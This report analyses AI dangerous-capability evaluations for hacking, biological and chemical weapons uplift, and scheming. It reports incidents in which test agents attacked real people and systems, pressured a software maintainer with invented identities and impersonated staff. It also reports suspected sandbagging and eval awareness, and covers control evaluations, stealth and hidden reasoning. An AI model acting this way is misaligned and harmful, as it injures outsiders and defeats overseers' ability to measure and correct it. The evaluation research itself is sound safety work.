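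To exclude shortcuts, ExploitGym counts a success only if a second AI system confirms that the model used the intended flaw. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it may leave out successes that would matter in a real attack. Evaluators can't ignore shortcuts, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Unlike the other four formats, uplift studies cover the case where the model gets stuck partway through the hospital network and a person working with it finishes the attack.

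### Choosing tasks by what attackers find expensive

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind complain that defenders can't work out what to do from a high score on a puzzle. They argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make attacks far cheaper. Finding a *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, can take an expert months. If a model did most of that work, many more people could carry out attacks that only well-funded groups can afford now.

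Suppose that in the hospital attack, the gang would need 10 hours to choose a target, 20 to buy a password and log in, 400 to find a way through the network unnoticed, and 20 to lock the files. A model that halves the time needed to choose a target saves 5 of those 450 hours, while one that halves the time spent finding a way through the network saves 200. An evaluator with room for only a few tasks should therefore test models on getting through the network unnoticed.

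Rodriguez and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. They first collected more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other attacks. They then chose seven typical kinds of attack from these, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on how common and severe each kind is and how much AI might help with it.

They then divided each kind of attack into the seven stages of a standard model, from researching the target to carrying out the final goal. To find the bottlenecks, the stages that take the most resources, they used records of past break-ins and asked experts to estimate the resources each stage had taken in historical cases. They then picked 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs that test the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

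The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. These percentages are rough because there were so few challenges per skill, but the model did best at evasion, which Rodriguez and colleagues think most cyber evaluations neglect. They suggest it did better there because evasion depends less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

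They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. That conclusion is now out of date, and it was based on weak elicitation even then. The model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, so it would almost certainly have run out before finishing a 32-step attack.

The method has held up better than the result, but it has two gaps. First, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring savings directly, for instance by comparing the model's time with a person's, and combining them into a "cost differential score", but they published mostly success rates. A defender still has to guess from those rates how much money or time an attacker would save. Second, records of past misuse show only what attackers tried with older models. They miss attacks that become worthwhile only once a model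 can do the part that takes too much money or time, so evaluators would need to use their judgment to add them.

### How fast is the ability growing?

UK AISI tracks progress with a set of narrow hacking tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models succeeded on apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

Success rates like these stop being useful as the tasks become easy, so UK AISI also estimates a time horizon at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Five doublings would bring that to about eight and a half hours, which would take 40 months at the slower rate and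 less than 24 at the faster one.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that UK AISI estimates take eight hours or more. UK AISI doesn't know whether these two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The set can't settle that question because its tasks are no longer hard enough. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the comparison between models fair, but it puts the published horizons well below what an attacker could get. The human times are another weakness, because UK AISI has measured them for only a little over a third of the tasks and uses experts' guesses for the rest.

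The same general trend appears in more than one organisation's tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Since 2019, they had doubled every 9.8 months on average.

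A developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how soon open models, whose files are published, will have the same ability. In 2026 UK AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays this small, restricting a closed model's hacking functions gives defenders about half a year to prepare.

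### Attacks on whole networks

UK AISI's cyber ranges come closer to the hospital attack. In one, "The Last Ones", the model has to complete 32 steps to get through a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs when UK AISI first tested it. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

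Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but UK AISI concludes from it that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one could be relying on an outdated result.

These networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with access to one machine. Suppose defenders were present, each of the 32 steps had an independent 2% chance of alerting them, and they shut the attacker out once alerted. A model that finishes an undefended network in 6 of 10 runs would finish this one in about 3 of 10. If the chance were 10% per step, it would finish in only about 2 of 100. The hospital's managers therefore can't learn much about their own risk from results on undefended ranges unless somebody also measures how often the model sets off alarms.

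Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, has some evidence on this. The Astra system card reports that Astra succeeded every time on Irregular's short simulations of network attacks but only 52% of the time on its evasion challenges. In a harder suite of long attack scenarios, Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once, compared with 6 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate on that suite was 59%. UK AISI says it is building new ranges and adding active defences to the existing ones.

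As of 26 October 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no newer result for a leading model on either of the two ranges. One reason may be that UK AISI lacked access to newer models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that the White House reportedly asked both companies to hold back later models until US authorities had tested them. But UK AISI did test Astra before release, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation. UK AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests for part of that period.

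### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level because the model could find flaws and build parts of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. That failure let OpenAI rule out the Critical level. A developer that "cannot rule out" the level, as OpenAI first said of Astra, no longer has a failed attempt by the model that it trusts as evidence, and has not yet confirmed a successful one. Classifying Astra as Critical later required positive evidence.

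The most relevant evidence came from tests on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, internet access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find unknown flaws and take over the program. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model. This rule matters because in most AI-assisted research of this kind, a person chooses where to look and stops the model from wasting time.

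After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, which would have made the result much less convincing. They told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

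Other tests gave similar results. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges modelled on the software that OpenAI uses to contain its own agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1. Irregular gave both models 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. In some of its solutions, Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because of elicitation, since Irregular's test environments had no internet access, while OpenAI let Astra search the web. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems but doesn't specify how many or which protections they must have, so an outsider can't check the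 verdict against a fixed standard. The evidence is strong enough to justify strict safeguards, but another company with the same results could have argued that its model fell just short of Critical.

The tests also cover only part of what an attacker would need to cause the disasters that OpenAI wants to prevent. Its scenarios include disrupting industrial control systems and breaking into international financial systems, causing billions of dollars in damage. For either, an attacker would need to have an exploit, understand the particular plant or bank, and stay hidden long enough to act. The browser and operating-system tests measure only the ability to develop an exploit, though that is probably the hardest of the three for unskilled attackers to obtain.

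### Two later verdicts

In November 2026 OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. According to thezvi, who reviewed the system card, OpenAI calls them the most capable cybersecurity models it has released. Among outside evaluators, UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi reads the results as a moderate gain and sees signs of possible sandbagging in some of UK AISI's work. GPT-6.2 Astra also recognised more often that it was being tested, which makes a finding of no improvement harder to trust.

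Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a model that needs 41 hours to break into a browser now gets the same label as one that needs an hour. thezvi suggests that a fifth level might be useful. Evaluators could also report the cost of a successful attack. Irregular already does something like this, estimating that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. The cost of an attack is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure, and it remains informative after models pass every threshold.

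Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% at rediscovering published flaws, on a far larger sample than the browser and operating system that OpenAI tested Astra on, so the score is better for measuring small differences between models. But finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, and a model might remember some of the flaws from its training data. The score therefore doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Testing that would require giving it the same targets, tools and time that OpenAI gave Astra.

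### When realistic tests reach real people

Evaluators who want to know what an attacker could do have good reasons to switch off a model's safeguards and let it use the internet. UK AISI did both in July 2026, when it ran seven models on two cyber ranges. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

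Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which UK AISI ran 43 times, so about a fifth of that model's runs went wrong. The other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were still pursuing their assigned task of retrieving data from the simulated network. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't explain every case. UK AISI isn't sure when, or whether, the agents understood that the people were real.

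Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that a few of its test environments had internet access by mistake and that some models used it to attack real systems. In the case with the most agents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the attack. Evaluation can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use, because evaluators remove protections that customers can't.

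Better instructions would help only partly. UK AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. But Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that when Anthropic reviewed the case, it found Mythos 5 very hard to divert once the attack had begun, even after telling the model it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

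UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. At the start of October it announced in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes:

- It controls internet access much more tightly, and evaluators have to justify any access they allow.
- It monitors evaluations while they run, so that it can block an action outside the exercise. In July, its general security monitoring had noticed the problem only afterwards.
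- It reviews the design of each test, including whether the model can solve the task by the intended route, and plans for the possibility that the model will try to go further.

Under these controls, a model may fail where the hospital gang would succeed, because the gang could download tools and look up the hospital's software. Evaluators can reduce this problem by copying the necessary tools and web pages into the closed network. They can also simulate outsiders. UK AISI used simulations to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software suppliers that were outside its task, and found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently.

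Evaluators could divide their tests as OpenAI did for Astra. It ran the hundreds of ExploitGym challenges offline, and allowed web access in a few long tests while experts watched. Such close supervision is expensive, which is a reason to save it for tests that a decision depends on.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that anyone can currently write instructions that prevent every such misunderstanding. But in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he calls refusing to test "the stupidest thing to do", because criminals will use the models anyway. That is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't justify leaving the connection open when evaluators could answer the same question on a closed network.

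Evaluations that don't test hacking ability also need containment. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, without reaching any private data. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack.

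## What should an evaluation of help with biological and chemical weapons measure?

Evaluators can let a model break into a copy of a real browser, but they can't ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon. They have to test a substitute for part of the work, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how good the substitutes are. The most common fear is that a model will help someone with little training make a known weapon. An evaluation of that risk should measure how much further such a person gets with the model than with a web search.

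### From quiz questions to the laboratory

The easiest substitute for measuring real help is a list of factual questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that many questions in WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, resemble a science quiz more than real work. A model can do well on them by knowing what is in textbooks, which an attacker could read anyway.

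Troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong. ProtocolQA gives models published laboratory protocols with errors added or details removed, and has them find the problem. Epoch AI doubts that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in the lab, and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Planning tasks require the model to make a series of decisions that depend on one another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has one set of such tasks called ABC-Bench and another called ABLE, in which the model designs proteins with specialised biology software. A model may fail a planning task that it could finish with a person checking each step. It may also write a sound plan that a novice couldn't carry out.

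In written uplift studies, some participants answer questions or write plans with a model's help, others do so without it, and experts mark the results. Participants do no laboratory work, so these studies leave out *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a trained biologist keeps a culture free of contamination largely by habit, and can often see at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Only work in a real laboratory tests whether novices can do these things.

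Developers combine these formats. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used knowledge questions, long written virology tasks, uplift trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

### What does it mean to outscore a virologist?

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and experts scored 21.1% on the part that requires no images.

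Because the experts scored only 21.1%, a model can score twice as high as they did and still get most of the questions wrong. The experts' score doesn't mean that virologists fail at four-fifths of their experiments, since at work they can try again or ask a colleague. Of the 279 questions, 107 are text-only, and a model's score on those is weak evidence of whether it could diagnose a problem from a photograph, which is often what a novice would need.

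Models have since outscored the experts on many tests of this kind. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased model with its biological content filters off, and the model beat every expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. It also did well on ABC-Bench and ABLE, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes GPT-5.6 Sol, too, as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. Such tests can no longer rule out danger in the strongest models, but they do show that a lack of book knowledge is unlikely to stop someone who uses one to try to make a weapon.

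### Three tests that didn't rule out much

In September 2024 OpenAI concluded that its model o1-preview could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help a novice, because making a weapon "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was developing a laboratory test of this with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before the test was finished. Its published evidence on laboratory skills came from three multiple-choice tests.

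Righetti, in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether the model clearly failed it. A test supports OpenAI's conclusion only if both are true.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (Gryphon) | 69.1%, near-final version | Not reported |
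| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4%, near-final version | 60%, with specialised software |

o1-preview matched the experts on ProtocolQA, which is probably easier than coaching a novice. Outsiders could not tell whether a score of 69.1% on the Gryphon test was a pass or a fail. Righetti notes that only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were free of errors. If the Gryphon questions had similar faults, 69.1% might be an expert's score.

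The model did clearly worse than experts on Cloning Scenarios, which asks about the results of complicated work with DNA. But FutureHouse built that test to see whether models could assist professional biologists, and some of its questions may be harder than anything a particular weapon requires. The model also had to answer each question in one go, without the experts' software. When the US AI Safety Institute later gave models such tools, the tools had no clear effect on their scores on this test.

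Righetti couldn't tell from these results whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High risk, and doubted that OpenAI could. The criticism is sound, because none of the three tests showed the model clearly failing at something clearly easier than the real task. It shows that the evidence was weak, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

In a reply to the article, the researcher who made BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%), but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7.1%. The two tests were meant to measure the same skill, yet they differed greatly on how far apart the models were. Another reader answered that BioLP-bench might be harder, since experts and o1-preview both scored about half as much on it as on ProtocolQA. That would explain the lower scores but not why the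 gap between the two models widened.

OpenAI later used a version of ProtocolQA without answer options, listed among the biological and chemical tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). This prevents the model from guessing or working backwards from the options, but the errors it has to find are still artificial.

### What written uplift studies add

Righetti also pieced together the results of a written study from several OpenAI documents. Novices answering long questions about biological threats scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% when they also had GPT-4o. At the midpoints of these ranges, scores with GPT-4o were about 2.4 times as high. Experts with the internet alone scored 30–50%, lower than the novices with GPT-4o.

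OpenAI separately reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% without a person's help. Righetti acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests. If it didn't, the novices and the model did far better together than either did alone, and testing only the model would have missed nearly all of the danger.

Ratios like 2.4 are easy to misread. Raising scores from 5% to 10% and raising them from 40% to 80% both double them, but only the second leaves people with mostly correct answers. Small groups add uncertainty. Suppose a study has ten people in each group, and individual scores typically vary by 20 percentage points. A measured gap of 35 points then has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true gap could be from roughly 17 to 53 points.

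Anthropic has run written trials for several models. It studied whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it ran one trial on virology protocols and another on creative biology. The protocol trial is more relevant to the danger from known pathogens, and the creative biology trial is more relevant to the danger that someone will invent a new pathogen.

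### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of help works in a laboratory. Righetti, a co-author, had earlier proposed a gold-standard trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half studied a biological science.

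The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them a list of materials, some of which were irrelevant.

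The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

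The models' answers partly explain the weak overall result. They gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have noticed but novices often can't. The participants' habits may also have contributed, since 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

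The trial also casts doubt on common assumptions about tacit knowledge. The organisers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA and producing the virus. Choosing the right DNA sequences depends partly on analysis, so better models could help with it even if they can't teach manual skill.

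### What can a null result rule out?

Few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

The trial does rule out very large effects for these models and users. A mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a typical student into a competent virologist within two months. The organisers had planned for 40.4% of the model group, or about 31 people, to complete the core sequence, but only four did.

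Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include a lower chance of success, no effect and a doubling. The researchers also added this analysis post hoc, after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful as a guide to what to test next than as proof of a benefit.

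A larger trial would narrow these ranges. It would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%. It would be cheaper to make progress through the intermediate steps the main outcome, since almost everyone gets through some of them, but a person who is further along when the trial ends may still never finish.

The results don't cover newer models. GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the trial, was available only for the trial's last two weeks. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the steps as separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

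Participants in the trial used stronger models than o1-preview, including o3, and most still couldn't finish. So OpenAI was probably right that o1-preview couldn't do much for novices in the laboratory, although the company's three tests didn't establish this.

### Known weapons and new ones

A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons. It is much less informative about CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. Such a team can hire people with good laboratory skills but may lack the rare specialist who can tell which new idea would work, so evaluators have to judge whether the model could replace that specialist.

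That is hard to score automatically, so Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capability relies on disqualifying weaknesses that the model shares with Mythos 5.1. According to MCNAIR's account of the Mythos 5.1 tests, that model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

This is less reassuring if the weaknesses come from poor elicitation than if they are real limits. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic saw two limitations in that earlier model: it wasted effort checking its own work, and it overcomplicated tasks. A skilled user might correct both with better instructions. Poor scientific judgement would be much harder for a user to correct, especially one who also lacks it.

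MCNAIR agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test of designing RNA sequences, MCNAIR estimates that the human participants received two to ten times the model's resources, which could have lowered the model's score. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although it had arranged one for other dangers.

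The margin was already thin by June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The verdict thus depended on distinguishing significant help from replacing the attackers' scarcest experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the novel-weapons threshold in August, so earlier and later verdicts may be based on different standards.

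### New tests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI has begun to test more directly for some of the abilities that matter for new weapons. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests.

| Test | What the model does | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis | Choosing which ideas are worth testing |
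| EUREKA-Bench | Develops new methods for predictions in biology | Scientific creativity that could open unexpected routes to harm |
| Simulated laboratory automation (Sequitur Research) | Designs and runs weeks of simulated work on harmless organisms | Doing laboratory work without human hands |
| Expert exercise on new threats | Responds to short, open-ended prompts from two pandemic scientists | An unskilled attacker's early search for ideas |

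Bio-Probe uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and hadn't made public, so the model can't have read the answers. But with so few results, a model with 60% accuracy and one with 75% would differ by only about three correct answers on average if each made one yes-or-no prediction per result.

EUREKA-Bench scores the accuracy of a method separately from its novelty. This is useful because an original idea that doesn't work helps neither a scientist nor an attacker. The tasks are computational, though, so a model could do well on them and still have poor judgement about experiments.

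The simulation by Sequitur Research could change how evaluators think about tacit knowledge, because a user's lack of manual skill matters less if a model can direct automated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The simulated facility was advanced and well equipped, so the test is much more relevant to a state or a company than to someone working in a garage. OpenAI has not yet set a score on the test that would indicate concerning uplift.

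In the expert exercise, the two scientists used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions and found that it struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. Because they deliberately used minimal prompts, the result offers some reassurance about an attacker who doesn't know what to ask, but is weak evidence about a specialist who would guide the model through each idea.

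### Chemistry

Chemical weapons have received fewer dedicated tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that it developed with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem contains 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

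Many older tests use openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether a model refuses. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could serve a legitimate chemist or an attacker. Scale tested about 30 models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. Models answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be misused. They were no more likely to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low.

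Some of a model's wrong answers may be refusals, so a developer would need to repeat the test with a helpful-only model. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, describes the aim as studying how much a novice can gain from a model. To measure that, someone would have to give the questions to novices with and without access to a model.

### Should developers wait for proof from a laboratory?

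Hong and colleagues argue that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in practice. The best evidence is their own trial, in which the models they chose had done well on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test but did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished. A developer that treated such scores as proof of danger would restrict legitimate biologists for little benefit.

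The main argument against waiting for each laboratory result is that a developer would always be making decisions about a new model using evidence from an old one. The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared 180 days later. If ability in biology grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which mainly measure software work, it would have doubled twice in that time. By April 2026, SecureBio was testing a model that beat all of its experts.

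Claude Opus 4 is a useful test case because Anthropic put it under stricter safeguards before the trial began, and participants then used it with the classifiers off. The null result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, since the trial could not rule out a doubling of success. But if Anthropic had stopped all development on the same evidence, that decision would have looked much too drastic after the trial.

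The evidence a developer needs should therefore depend on what it plans to do. Expert-level scores on troubleshooting and written uplift tests are enough to justify filters on a narrow range of requests, which the developer can loosen later. A long halt to development needs stronger evidence, such as success by novices in a laboratory. Developers could make the cheaper tests more informative by repeating the same laboratory trial about once a year and giving each generation of models the same written tests. They would then have some basis for estimating how much a ten-point gain on a troubleshooting test changes what a novice can do in a laboratory.

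## What should an evaluation of scheming measure?

Tests for scheming treat the model itself as the suspected attacker, whereas tests of hacking or biology skills mainly address what people might do with the model. Suppose a developer has a model write code for the software that runs its safety tests. A model with goals of its own might leave a flaw in that code so that a dangerous successor passes. The developer needs to know whether the model could do this unnoticed and whether it would try.

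Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could use tests to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way. Many of them worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming. They split the risk into three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes a catastrophe, if it schemes)

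If a developer estimates these three probabilities at 50%, 10% and 10%, the risk is their product, 0.5%. If tests then show that the model can scheme, the first probability rises to 100% and the risk doubles to 1%. Balesni and colleagues expect any such estimates to be badly calibrated, and use the formula mainly to organise the argument.

Capability evaluations provide evidence on whether a model can scheme and how much harm it could do, while propensity evaluations provide evidence on whether it will. A model may be inclined to scheme but bad at it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that outside testers found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts still thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was too poor at hiding its actions and understanding its situation. That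 reasoning would not hold for a later model with the same tendency that was better at both.

### Why test ability first?

Balesni and colleagues would base the argument that a model is safe mainly on what the model can do, because researchers hadn't agreed on whether or how anyone could show that a model wouldn't scheme. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop it, or that the company's safeguards would prevent one. Evidence of good behaviour could support these arguments but not replace them.

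To argue that a model can't scheme, a developer needs a rule-out evaluation. If the model can't work out that deceiving its overseers would help it, any bad goals it has should be easy to spot. The one exception is that someone could secretly train a model to insert flaws in code, even if the model could never have planned this itself, so the developer also has to protect the training data.

A model may have a reason to fail these tests. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with very dangerous hacking abilities that gets a medium rating because it sandbags, or underperforms on purpose. A developer might argue that a model isn't capable of sandbagging on a hacking test, but that argument is circular for a scheming test, which measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. The developer would instead have to monitor the model for signs of sandbagging or train it on examples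 of good performance. Such training worked best in the sandbagging experiments, but for a scheming test it requires examples of expert deception, which may be hard to obtain.

Safeguards need a different kind of test, which Balesni and colleagues call a control evaluation. A blue team describes the company's safeguards, and a red team tries to get past them as a scheming model would. A judge decides whether each attack is fair and sufficiently serious. If an attack works, the blue team must improve the safeguards, and the process repeats until the red team has no more attacks that the judge accepts.

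A red team's result is reassuring only if the team is better than the model at beating the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues think this is plausible for now, because people can learn from failed attacks, while a model would probably get caught the first time it tried. But they know of no reliable way to prove this, and it may not hold for much more capable models. A red team may also test the safeguards less thoroughly if its members profit from an early release, so they suggest paying the team partly for the flaws it finds.

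### What would a scheming model have to be good at?

A scheming model first has to realise that someone with different goals has power over it. It then has to pretend to cooperate and wait, get around oversight, or change that person's mind. Evaluators divide these steps into smaller abilities that they can test separately.

*Situational awareness* is the ability to discover and use facts about one's own circumstances. In Google DeepMind's "Max Tokens" task, the model has to write a long answer, but a setting in its configuration cuts off its output. The model can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

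*Stealth* is the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works in customer support and tries to resolve as many requests as possible. It can work faster by ignoring the rules, but another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. The evaluators give the model its aim, so success is evidence of ability but not of a tendency to break rules for its own reasons.

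A scheming model would also benefit from planning without visible reasoning. Balesni and colleagues distinguish between *visible* scheming reasoning, which a monitor can easily spot in the output, *obfuscated* reasoning, which is in the output but disguised, and *hidden* reasoning, which takes place inside the model or in notes that nobody monitors. Evaluators can look for hidden planning by giving a model multi-step problems and having it answer without writing anything down first.

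Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's answer. These figures support monitoring the model's reasoning, but they can't show that the transcripts include every step that mattered.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, uses a similar list, with sections on opaque reasoning, keeping secrets, and careful and decisive action. Care matters because a scheming model may get only one chance, and a clumsy attempt would alert the developer.

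### Google DeepMind's rule-out test

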